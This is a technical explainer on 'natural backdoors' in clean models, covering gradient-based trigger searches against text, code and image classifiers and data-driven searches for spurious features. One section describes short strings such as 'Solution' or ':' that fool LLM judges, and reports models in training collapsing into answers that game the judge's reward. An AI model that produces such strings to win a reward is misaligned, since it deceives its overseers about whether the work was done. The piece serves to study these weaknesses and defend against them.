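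The search is feasible because a model first turns text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These numbers can vary continuously, so the searcher can compute a gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when each number changes slightly.

One method uses the gradient to rank substitutions. If *e* is the embedding of the current word, *e′* that of a possible replacement and ∇L the gradient, the estimated change in the loss is:

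(e′ − e) · ∇L

The searcher computes this value for every word in the vocabulary and tries the words with the lowest values. Another method moves the embedding a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, without requiring the result to match a real word, and then picks the word with the nearest embedding.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is at (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). The estimated change is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 for a word at (0, 1) and −1 for a word at (1, 0.5), so the word at (0, 1) ranks first. A relaxed step that subtracts 0.1 times the gradient leads to (0.95, 0.2). The nearest word is still the current one, so rounding undoes the step. A step twice as long rounds to the word at (1, 0.5) instead of the higher-ranked word at (0, 1).

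Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried both methods in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and found that ranking converged faster. However, ranking uses a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. The estimate can be badly wrong, so the searcher still has to run the model on the top-ranked candidates.

### One search, step by step

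Wallace and colleagues did not use the term "natural backdoor", but they searched clean models for fixed words that produce a chosen label on any input. In one search, they wanted a sentiment classifier to label positive film reviews negative:

1. Choose the length of the trigger, here three words, and put "the the the" in front of every review.
2. Run a batch of positive reviews through the model, compute the loss for the label "negative", and average the gradient at each of the three positions.
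3. For each position, rank the whole vocabulary with the formula above and keep the best candidates, for example 20.
4. Going from left to right, run the model with these candidates in place and keep the few sequences with the lowest actual loss. This is called a beam search.
5. Repeat with new batches until the words settle, then measure the result on reviews that the search did not use.

The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, an attack success rate of 70.9%. The success rate was 54% with a single word and 87% with ten. Searches from different random starts ended with similar losses, so the model probably has many triggers of about the same strength.

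Before searching, Wallace and colleagues removed sentiment words from the vocabulary. Otherwise the search could have returned a word like "awful", which is a good reason to call a review negative. The definition of a backdoor relies on a human judge, and the exclusion list replaces part of that judgment. Lists of sentiment words are easy to find, but most tasks have no equivalent, so the searcher has to read the triggers afterwards and decide which ones count as backdoors.

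### Trigger words that matched a flaw in the data

The same search gave a more informative result on natural language inference. Here a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis certainly true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or certainly false (contradiction). Wallace and colleagues trained models on SNLI, a large public dataset, and searched for a single word to put in front of the hypothesis.

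The search found the word "nobody", which cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less in all three models tested, including one that was not used in the search. One model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

A year earlier, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had shown where such a response could come from. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many took the same shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write an entailed sentence, they used more general words, replacing "dog" with "animal" or a beach with "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged these general words, because their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors."

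These habits left a dataset artefact so strong that a simple classifier could guess 67% of the SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone, without seeing the premise. Always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

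The value is zero if a word is as common in a class as chance would predict, and positive if it is more common. They added 100 to every count to keep very rare words from topping the list by accident.

When Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI this way, "nobody" came first for contradiction. They also used words with a high PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. Their work is an early case of a trigger search on a clean model leading back to a flaw in its training data. The flaw was already documented, so the search result could be checked. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most telling words are not very frequent, so a model can learn from a small part of its data to let one word override almost everything else in the input.

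"Nobody" is a negation, so it arguably should affect the answer. "Championship" is a better example because it isn't a negation but still cut accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1% in all three models. But an added detail can turn a hypothesis that must be true into one that only might be, so human labels for the altered pairs would have made the result stronger.

Dataset artefacts do not explain every text trigger. Wallace and colleagues repeated the comparison on models that answer questions about a paragraph. Some trigger words, such as "because" for "why" questions, often appeared next to the right answers in the data. But triggers they built from such words worked only slightly better than inserting the desired answer by itself.

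Natural language inference datasets still contain artefacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess the labels without the premise when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, and that different language models seem to leave similar clues.

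### Fourteen clean text models

In the text half of the study that found "tomatoes", Tao and colleagues ran the broadest search of ordinary text classifiers. They downloaded 14 clean models: five trained on IMDB reviews, five on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and four that sort AG News articles into four topics. Each search used only 40 reviews or 80 articles. They report triggers of at most ten words with a success rate above 80% for all 14 models, although in the appendix they claim this only for "most" of the triggers for the review models.

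On Rotten Tomatoes, four words were enough to exceed a 94% success rate on three of the models. On the news models, two to six words exceeded 90%. Like the image results, these rates include inputs that already belong to the target class. If the classes are equally large, the same correction lowers 80% to 60% and 94% to 88% for the review models. For a universal trigger on the four news topics, it lowers 90% to about 87%.

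The ten-word limit is generous for Rotten Tomatoes, where each review is a single sentence and ten added words can make up a third of the input. Tao and colleagues also seem to have allowed sentiment words such as "refreshing". The shorter triggers are better evidence of natural backdoors, particularly those for news topics, but someone would still have to check that the words do not simply name the topic.

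### Variable names as triggers in code models

A code model is a language model trained on programs. In code, a trigger can be the name of a variable or function. This largely removes the doubt about human judgement, because renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does, so a faulty program is still faulty.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched for such names in clean code models. They trained three older models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) on four tasks, and used two newer ones (StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) as published, testing these only on writing summaries. Their search tool, EliBadCode, ranks substitutions by gradient, much as Wallace and colleagues did, but considers only tokens that can form a legal name.

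| Task | What the trigger should do | Result across models |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (C/C++) | Change "defective" to "not defective", or the reverse | Success rate 2.84% to 73.82% |
| Code search (Python) | Raise a piece of code in the results for queries containing "file" or "data" | Average position 24% to 32% of the way down the list |
| Summarisation (Python) | Swap "open" and "close", or "read" and "write", in the summary | Success rate 0.98% to 22.43% |
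| Code repair (Java) | Swap "true" and "false", or "==" and "!=", in the repaired code | Success rate 1.21% to 9.07% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models. They examined 44 scenarios, which are combinations of a model and a target, not separate backdoors. Of the 38 scenarios with a success rate, 30 are below 10% and only three are above 50%. None reaches 80%, the minimum used in earlier searches of image and text models. A name that changes one summary in twenty is a weakness, but it does not override the rest of the input as a backdoor does.

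All three rates above 50% come from defect detection, in CodeBERT and UniXcoder. These models classify only 61% and 66% of ordinary programs correctly on this two-answer task. The definition of a backdoor requires a model that works, and a model with accuracy this low may change its answers easily. One trigger is the name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", which made CodeBERT classify a defective function as sound. An attacker could insert this name, though no programmer would type it by accident.

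Because GPT-3.5's weights are not public, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate its summaries, searched that model for triggers, and tried three of them on GPT-3.5. One of the three worked, on 12% of the functions.

#### What the study found about causes

To test whether the data were responsible, Chen and colleagues computed how often each token in the training code appeared with the target word, as a share of the token's occurrences. They called a token biased if this share was more than three standard deviations above the average for all tokens. Each of the six CodeBERT triggers they checked for code search and summarisation contained at least one biased token, and removing that token weakened the trigger much more than removing any other. In one code-search trigger, for example, deleting "filename" moved the average position from 31% to 41% of the way down the list.

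But in all six triggers, the biased token is the target word itself or contains it. The trigger for "file" includes "filename", the trigger for "data" includes "data", and the one that turns "open" into "close" includes "close" and "Close". A function with a variable called "close" quite often does close something, so a model that uses the name isn't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment shows that these tokens drive the response, but not that the model picked up an accident of the dataset, as the inference models did with "nobody". Even five biased tokens together worked only slightly better than five random ones.

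Chen and colleagues then retrained CodeBERT for defect detection, changing one of seven training settings at a time, such as the batch size or the learning rate. The success rate of the original triggers stayed near 40%. They call dataset bias "one of the causes" in their findings but the primary cause in their conclusion. Their experiments support only the weaker claim, because they analysed the data for search and summarisation but the training for defect detection, and so did not compare the two causes on the same task.

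#### Existing defences

Four defences designed for planted backdoors gave inconsistent results. On defect detection with CodeBERT, the triggers had an average success rate of 37.7% before any defence was applied. Cleaning suspicious names out of the input lowered it to 15.4%, and discarding suspicious training examples lowered it to 23.6%. Another data filter raised it to 43.6%, and a modified training loss raised it to 47.1%.

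Unlearning, which retrains the model on examples that contradict the trigger's effect, did far better. It lowered the rate to 1.9% in CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 1.2% in UniXcoder, with no loss of accuracy in either. However, the test triggers came from the same search tool that the defence uses, and Chen and colleagues warn that unlearning offers no direct protection against triggers the search missed.

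#### How ScanNBT looks for more triggers

That limitation led them to build ScanNBT, a search that tries to find many different triggers. EliBadCode keeps improving a single trigger, so the candidates it collects on the way share most of their tokens. ScanNBT works in rounds:

1. Start with random tokens and improve them by gradient, as before.
2. Stop when the success rate has not risen for ten updates in a row, and record the best trigger so far.
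3. Ban every token in that trigger, and start again with random tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues compared the two tools on CodeBERT. They measured variety as the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens in all the triggers found. In the most striking case, variety rose from 0.21 to 0.93 for triggers that make sound code look defective or the reverse. Average success rose only from 20.86% to 22.03% on defect detection and from 6.84% to 7.39% on summarisation, and it fell slightly on code repair, from about 6.4% to 6.2%. Running times were similar, at about 15 minutes per target for defect detection and five hours for code repair.

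The gain in variety comes largely from ScanNBT's ban on reusing tokens from earlier rounds. More interestingly, success did not collapse as the bans accumulated, which suggests that the responses don't depend on a handful of names and that removing one trigger will leave others. The ban also means that if one token works in several combinations, ScanNBT will record only one of them. Measuring that token's strength would require testing it separately.

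### What replaces the target class in a large language model

A chatbot writes text and has no fixed list of labels, so the searcher has to define the target. The target can be a refusal, if the worry is that some harmless phrase makes the model decline ordinary requests. It can also be a verdict such as "yes" or "no", a score above some threshold, or a kind of content. For example, in 2019 Wallace and colleagues searched for a prefix that made GPT-2, an early language model, more likely to produce thirty racist sentences they had written. They then read 100 of the model's continuations and judged 63% to be explicitly racist. Measuring success this way requires a human reader or a second classifier, which adds its own errors.

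The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues discusses "natural trojans" in language models, but the work it describes there compares attention in clean models and models with planted trojans. Attention is the weights that determine how much each token influences the model's processing of the others. Like detectors that examine fine-tuned weights, this comparison may help to distinguish the two kinds of model. It provides little evidence about natural triggers, because it does not search the clean models for any. A clean model could show normal attention on ordinary text and still respond strongly to a phrase that nobody has tried.

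### Short strings that fool model judges

The best recent evidence comes from language models used as judges. A judge takes a question, a correct reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the candidate is correct. Developers use these verdicts as rewards when training other models. A judge is convenient to search because it is effectively a two-class classifier. The target class is "yes", and the success rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

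Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run failed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was producing short phrases such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. They then submitted ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", as complete answers to five sets of questions.

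| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one string on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The condition about human judgement holds more clearly here than for most text triggers, because no reader would accept a colon as the solution to a maths problem. The strings behave like natural backdoors for the two large open models at the top of the table, while for the others they are shortcuts that work on some questions but usually fail. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not cover the newest models.

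*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes the failure to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer, and says larger models do this more. Zhao and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but one of their experiments partly supports this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the two answers to compare, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also contribute. The acceptance rate also does not rise steadily with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose between the smallest model and those with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again above that.

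Zhao and colleagues chose their ten strings by hand. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automates the search without gradients. It prompts the judge with a question and a cue that a solution follows, and collects the judge's most probable continuations of one to seven tokens. It then submits each one as an answer and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". The resulting strings look ordinary, and a model in training might produce them by itself, whereas gradient searches often return gibberish.

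The study mainly reports a success rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, but it counts a question as a success if any string in the pool works, and one pool had 936 strings. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%, which is fairer to compare with other triggers. Some strings were much stronger, such as the answer "Okay," which made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of the questions it had previously marked wrong, depending on the set.

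Replacing the whole answer is also an extreme test. When Li and colleagues instead added the string to the end of a wrong solution, the average success rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge (a specialised judge), 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. This test is closer to the definition of a classifier trigger because it keeps the original input.

The strings also need sorting by type. Many of those that fooled Omni-Judge contained formatting marks or verdict words, and once Li and colleagues filtered these out, the success rate of replacement answers against it fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because plain text fools it too. Cleaning inputs could therefore protect Omni-Judge from most of these strings, but it would not protect Qwen3-30B.

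Strings found using a small yes-or-no judge also raised the scores given by a much larger model that rates answers from 1 to 5. Among answers that deserved rejection, the share scoring 4 or more rose from 37.7% without the strings to 80.9% with them, so the strings do not account for all of the 80.9%.

Li and colleagues also trained models with Qwen3-30B as the judge, without giving them any trigger strings. In five of ten runs on one set of maths problems and three of ten on another, the models collapsed into giving answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Training a model against a judge is therefore also a search for the judge's triggers, so anyone doing it should read a sample of the highest-scoring answers during the run.

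## Searching the data for patterns the model may exploit

Trigger inversion starts from the model and produces a pattern that someone then has to interpret. Researchers can instead start with features they can already name, such as the hour a satellite took a picture or the presence of a bird feeder, and test whether the model's predictions depend on them. This requires more information about each picture than its class label.

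### Comparing error rates within a class

Reese and colleagues describe one version of this method in the TrojAI final report. They begin with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The true class Y (say, "hospital") and the attributes Z₁ to Z_K (such as hour and cloud cover) all have arrows to the picture X, which has an arrow to the model's answer Ŷ. The attributes affect how the picture looks but not what the building is. The variable M is 1 when Ŷ differs from Y and 0 otherwise.

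Reese and colleagues want to know how much the error rate would change if someone altered one attribute and left the class alone. For attribute Z_i, class y and two values z and z′, they call this the conditional average causal effect:

ACE = E[M | do(Z_i = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z_i = z′), Y = y]

E stands for an average, so each term is an error rate. The "do" means that someone sets the attribute to that value, rather than selecting the pictures that happen to have it. Nobody can retake the pictures in a satellite archive at a different hour, so Reese and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another. Under that assumption, the error rate among pictures that already have a value equals the rate that setting it would produce, so the tester only has to count errors.

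A gap between two error rates can be luck if the groups are small. Suppose the model misclassifies m of the n pictures with value z, and m′ of the n′ pictures with value z′. Let p = m/n, p′ = m′/n′, and let p* = (m + m′)/(n + n′) be the error rate of both groups together. The score is the z-score of a standard test for comparing two proportions:

S = (p − p′) / √[ p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) ]

The numerator estimates the causal effect, and the denominator is the standard error the estimate would have if the attribute made no difference. Reese and colleagues compute the score only when each group contains at least five errors and five correct answers. The whole model's vulnerability score is the largest S across all attributes, pairs of values and classes.

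For example, suppose the model misclassifies 630 of 2,000 test pictures of hospitals: 90 of the 200 taken between 8:00 and 9:00 (45%) and 540 of the other 1,800 (30%). The pooled rate is 630/2,000, or 0.315, and the standard error is √(0.315 × 0.685 × (1/200 + 1/1,800)), or about 0.0346. The score is 0.15/0.0346, or about 4.3.

With ten times as many pictures and the same two error rates, the score would be 13.7. So a high score means a gap almost certainly exists, but it can still be modest. In both versions of the example, the model recognises 55% of the hospitals photographed at the bad hour, so the hour is far from being a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture. Anyone who reports the score should report p and p′ with it.

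The score also ignores which wrong label the model gives, because Reese and colleagues study only untargeted vulnerabilities. A small change would adapt it to natural backdoors. Instead of counting all errors, the score would count, for each possible target class *t*, the pictures of other classes that the model labels *t*. An attribute that raises this count in many source classes is a candidate trigger.

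Researchers who study "error slices" (groups of inputs on which a model does unusually badly) make much the same comparison. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a study of medical images, looks for attributes that go with a much higher error rate inside a single class. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the images must be ones the model did not train on, because a deep network fits its training data so closely that its few mistakes there are weak evidence of how it handles new images.

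### The satellite test

Reese and colleagues tried the score on satellite images from *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017), a public dataset built to help models recognise what buildings and land are used for. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which reached 67% accuracy on about 60 classes. For each class, they then tried many ways of splitting the images in two by hour, month, longitude or cloud cover, and kept the most extreme score.

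For military facilities, the most extreme scores were −14.3 for the hour (8:00 to 9:00) and −15.5 for longitude (zones 36 to 40 of a standard grid that divides the globe into 60 strips). Reese and colleagues explain that the minus sign in the longitude result means fewer errors inside the window. If they used the same convention for the hour, the model recognised military facilities more reliably between 8:00 and 9:00 than at other times. A shortcut could explain this, because if many training pictures of bases came from that hour, the model could have learned to treat the light or the shadows as a sign of a base.

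#### Many comparisons

Keeping the most extreme of many scores exaggerates the result, and a larger search exaggerates it more. If Reese and colleagues tried every window in the ranges they list, they compared 288 hour windows, 72 month windows, 1,560 longitude windows and 21 cloud thresholds per class. That is about 120,000 comparisons over 62 classes, many of them overlapping.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. At a 5% risk, a single comparison needs a score beyond ±1.96, while each of 120,000 comparisons needs one beyond about ±5.1. The invented hospital score of 4.3 would fail in a search that large, but it would pass if the tester had searched only the 288 hour windows for hospitals. A score of −14.3 passes easily, so picking the best window can't explain the result.

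A held-out set would add an unbiased estimate of the gap. The tester picks the window on one half of the data and computes a single score on the other half, and that score needs no correction. All pictures of a place have to go in the same half, because the dataset contains repeat views and the second half would otherwise partly repeat the first. Christie and colleagues report that only 21.2% of their image sequences consist of a single picture, and the longest has 41.

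Repeat views also inflate the score, because the formula treats every picture as independent evidence. *Geography-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) counts 53,041 images in the test split, and Christie and colleagues count about 17,000 marked objects, or roughly three pictures per object. In the worst case, the model gets all the pictures of an object right or all of them wrong, and they all fall on the same side of the window. The score would then shrink by a factor of √3, to about −8. Its magnitude would still be well above 5.1, so there is very probably a real difference between the two groups of pictures.

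#### Hour or place

It is much less certain that the hour causes the difference. The dataset's timestamps are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and Reese and colleagues do not mention converting them to local time. Satellites of this kind tend to pass over a place at about the same local time each day, often in the late morning, so the UTC hour of a picture largely depends on its longitude. Zones 36 to 40 run from 30° to 60° east, which includes much of the Middle East and East Africa. Between 8:00 and 9:00 UTC, the local solar time there is between 10:00 and 13:00. Both extreme scores may well reflect the model being better at recognising bases in one part of the world, perhaps because they stand out against the desert.

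Neither a correction for multiple comparisons nor a held-out set would reveal this, because hour and place are correlated in both halves of the data. Assuming that the attributes are independent hides the problem.

The attributes also carry information about the class. Christie and colleagues trained one model only on metadata, such as location, time, sun angle and object size. It had an F1 score of 0.426 on military facilities, against an average of 0.193 over all classes. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most members of a class with few false alarms. A model given only the pictures scored 0.509 on military facilities.

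This dependence does less harm, because every comparison stays within one class. A model even needs it to learn the shortcut, since it could hardly associate an hour with military bases if the two were unrelated in its training data. The causal interpretation does require that, among pictures of military facilities, the hour be unrelated to anything else that makes a picture easy or hard to classify.

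Three further tests would help. The tester could recompute the hour score within a single longitude zone. The tester could also compare pictures of the same base taken inside and outside the window, if the dataset has them, to hold the place constant. The most direct test is to edit only the shadows in a picture and see whether the model's answer changes. This performs the intervention that "do" denotes in the formula instead of assuming it is unnecessary. Until someone runs tests like these, −14.3 is good evidence that the model's accuracy on military facilities is uneven, but weak evidence of a pattern an adversary could use.

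*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding error slices, offers another check. A high error rate in a subgroup may only reflect sloppy grouping, so the method keeps a suspected pattern only if errors become more likely as the pattern gets stronger. This check suits cloud cover well. If clouds confuse the model, it should make more errors at 60% cover than at 30%.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

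Satellite images come with metadata, but most photographs in public datasets have little beyond a class label. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) generates the missing attributes automatically, adjusts the error rates to account for mistakes in those attributes, and then ranks the weakest groups. Without the adjustment, wrong tags distort the measured error rates. For example, if the true error rates are 45% with an attribute and 30% without it, and a fifth of the images tagged with the attribute lack it, the measured rate for the tagged group is only 42%.

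That method still needs someone to choose the dimensions in advance. *S²COPE* (2026) instead has a model propose descriptions of the images. One of its tests used 29,967 close-up photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign lesions. The model proposed "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" without being given any names of artefacts.

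The same study then inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right, and the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. A sticker beside a lesion doesn't make it benign, so this is close to a natural backdoor with a known origin in the data. It is dangerous because a patient with a malignant lesion might go untreated. However, earlier studies had described the patches, so the experiment shows that the method can rediscover a known artefact, which is easier than finding a new one.

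Even with automatic descriptions, the pictures can be divided up in different ways. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that people may define and label the attributes of the same data very differently. For example, one person may use a single "sticker" attribute where another separates orange stickers from green ones. Each of the two narrower attributes will then have fewer pictures and a lower score.

### Objects that occur together

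Some datasets list every object in a photograph, which makes it possible to look for objects that regularly accompany a class. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the conference version of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, do this with a graph. It has one point for each kind of object, and a line between two points records how many photographs contain both. The search then goes as follows:

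1. Rank the objects by how central they are in the graph. One measure counts an object's neighbours, and another counts how often the object lies on the shortest path between two others.
2. Take a central object as the possible trigger and collect the classes that occur with it.
3. Ignore connections between those classes that rest on fewer than 15 photographs, and pick a large set of classes that have no remaining connections to one another. Otherwise a model later trained on these photographs might learn to associate objects other than the trigger with the target class.
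4. Keep the result if it has at least five classes, each with 200 photographs without the trigger and 50 with it.

In ImageNet, the search found chain-link fences in photographs of tigers, cougars and baseball players, and doormats in photographs of several breeds of dog. In Open Images, a collection whose labels people have checked, jeans appeared with guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas.

These objects are only possible triggers, and they become backdoors only because Wenger and colleagues relabel the photographs. For the triggers and target classes they tried, models trained on the Open Images photographs without relabelling assigned 0% of the pictures containing the trigger to the target class, compared with 68% after relabelling.

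This is expected, because the search favours objects that appear with many different classes. If jeans appear equally often with ten classes, jeans don't help a model tell those classes apart. A natural backdoor is more likely to come from an object that appears with one class and hardly any other. The searcher could use the same graph to find such objects. For each object, they would compute the share of its photographs that belong to each class and look for shares close to 100%, much as Gururangan and colleagues did with words. Wenger and colleagues suggest using their method to look for spurious correlations.

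The quality of the object labels limits both searches. Open Images has labels for all the objects in a photograph, but for ImageNet, Wenger and colleagues had to generate the extra labels with outside software. If that software fails to label fences, the graph will not include them.

### Patterns computed from the dataset

A pattern in the data can be a statistical signal as well as an object. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) searched ImageNet for statistical signals that are associated with particular labels, then tested whether adding them to images changes trained models' predictions. The signals are built from the dataset's statistics without being optimised against any model, which is the main difference from trigger inversion and most adversarial attacks.

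With 1,000 classes and many possible patterns, some patterns will match a label by chance, so Mandal and colleagues use statistical controls to remove random correlations. Damaging a picture can also change the label a model gives it, even without any special pattern, so they compare the signals with generic corruptions and find the signals more targeted. The signals also work on models of different designs, which suggests that the weakness comes from the dataset rather than one model's quirks.

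It is less clear whether the signals are strong enough to count as backdoors. According to a machine-written summary of the study by Mandal and colleagues, posted on the document-sharing site DocShare, the target class moved up the model's ranking and entered the top few answers but did not consistently take first place. A trigger must determine the model's answer, and if the summary is accurate, most of these signals only influence it.

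### Features that are enough by themselves

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough search of ImageNet for spurious features. They call such a feature harmful if it makes the model choose a class when no object of that class is in the picture. Bird feeders are an example. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of a feeder in another 15%. Models learned to label a feeder "hummingbird" even when there was no bird.

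Harmful features cause two kinds of error. In the first, the model applies a label to a picture outside the class, such as "hummingbird" to a feeder with no bird. A normal accuracy test doesn't reveal this error because the test set contains hardly any pictures like that. In the second, the model confuses one class with another. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the model labels some fountains "fireboat". The second error is closer to a backdoor because the feature overrides a correct answer. Feeders can cause it too, since the models labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

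#### How the search works

The search combines the training pictures with the inside of the model, and so needs no list of attributes. Just before its answer, a network represents the picture as a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight for class *k*, adds up the products, and adds a constant to get the score for that class. Neuhaus and colleagues collect the lists of products, ψ(x), for all the training pictures of one class. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the lists vary most. If *v* is one of these directions and ψ̄ the average list, the contribution of *v* to the class score is:

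α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) · (v · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

Suppose a picture is represented by only two numbers, which exceed the class average by 2 and 1, and the classifier gives both a weight of 1. The picture's score is then 3 above the class average. The method splits this difference between two directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The picture differs from the average by 2 along the first and −1 along the second, and the classifier's weights along them are 1.4 and −0.2. The first direction therefore contributes 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and the second −0.2 × −1 = 0.2, which add up to the full 3. In a real classifier, one such contribution may turn out to measure the presence of bird feeders.

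To find out what a part measures, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to make α as large as possible. This produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network but recognisable shapes in a network trained to resist small perturbations, so they used the second kind. For each class, they took the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten whose generated images the model most confidently assigned to that class.

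A person then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest α, and heat maps of the regions that mattered. The person marked a direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five pictures consistently contained that thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

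As with trigger inversion, the total depends on the criteria. An earlier search, used to build the Salient ImageNet dataset, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it did not require a feature to be harmful, and it missed the bird feeder. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that heat-map methods can miss some spurious behaviour, such as sensitivity to geometric changes in the picture, which has no particular location to highlight.

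#### Testing the features on real photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues checked their findings on photographs from outside ImageNet. They ranked nine million photographs from Open Images by α and looked for ones that contained the feature but not the class object. They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and called the collection Spurious ImageNet.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures a model's dependence on a spurious feature. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability for the class to a randomly chosen real picture of that class than to a picture with the feature but not the object. A model that did not rely on the feature would score 1. The network used in the search averaged 0.630, so the picture without the object got the higher probability in 37% of such pairs. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850. The same design scored 0.917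 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. None of the ImageNet classifiers in the main comparison scored above 0.93, and some classes, such as "flagpole", remained badly affected.

The photographs are strong evidence that the problem exists, because they are real and unedited, but they don't reliably indicate how often it occurs. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it, so those four will look worse than networks not used in the selection. We also can't tell from these photographs what share of all bird feeders a model would classify as hummingbirds.

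The collection also doesn't measure an attack success rate. When a photograph shows only a feeder against the sky, the model still has to choose one of its 1,000 classes, and "hummingbird" may be the closest available class. The photographs with bees are better evidence, but there are only a few of them. To test for a backdoor, someone would have to add feeders to photographs from many other classes and count how many the model then labels "hummingbird".

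#### Later searches

More recent methods look for the same features inside newer networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces which internal features lead a vision transformer to its answer. It analysed one picture from each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features and found the spurious feature in every case, including the graffiti that makes models answer "freight car". As with the skin patches, the method was tested on features that were already known.

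*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the boxes that annotators drew around the main object in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. A vision transformer cuts a picture into 196 small squares, and the boxes show which squares cover the object. They can help establish that a model relies on the background, but someone still has to work out what in the background matters.

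These searches are still necessary for larger models. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* cites evidence that even models with billions of parameters, trained on vast and varied datasets, learn spurious features.

### What each route misses

A search that starts from the data can test only attributes that someone has recorded or can name. The frequency triggers that Tao and colleagues found in clean models look like faint ripples, and no metadata field or object label would have led anyone to them. Neuhaus and colleagues don't need a list of attributes, but they too keep only patterns that a person can recognise in five photographs.

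The data also have to contain examples of the pattern. The TrojAI score needs at least five errors and five correct answers in each group, so it cannot measure the effect of a yellow sticker on a stop sign if the test set has no stop signs with stickers. Trigger inversion does not have this limit because it makes its own altered pictures.

Trigger inversion may return a pattern nobody can name, which gives little idea of what to look for in the training data. It is also designed to find small changes. A bird feeder that fills a third of the picture would exceed most size limits, so the search would miss it even if the model labeled every picture with a feeder "hummingbird".

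The searcher can use each route to test findings from the other. If inversion returns a patch that the searcher can't interpret, they can look for training pictures that activate the same internal features and see what those pictures have in common. If a data search turns up a bird feeder as a possible trigger, the searcher can cut feeders out of photographs, paste them at several sizes onto pictures of other classes, and compare the attack success rate with that of random objects of the same size.

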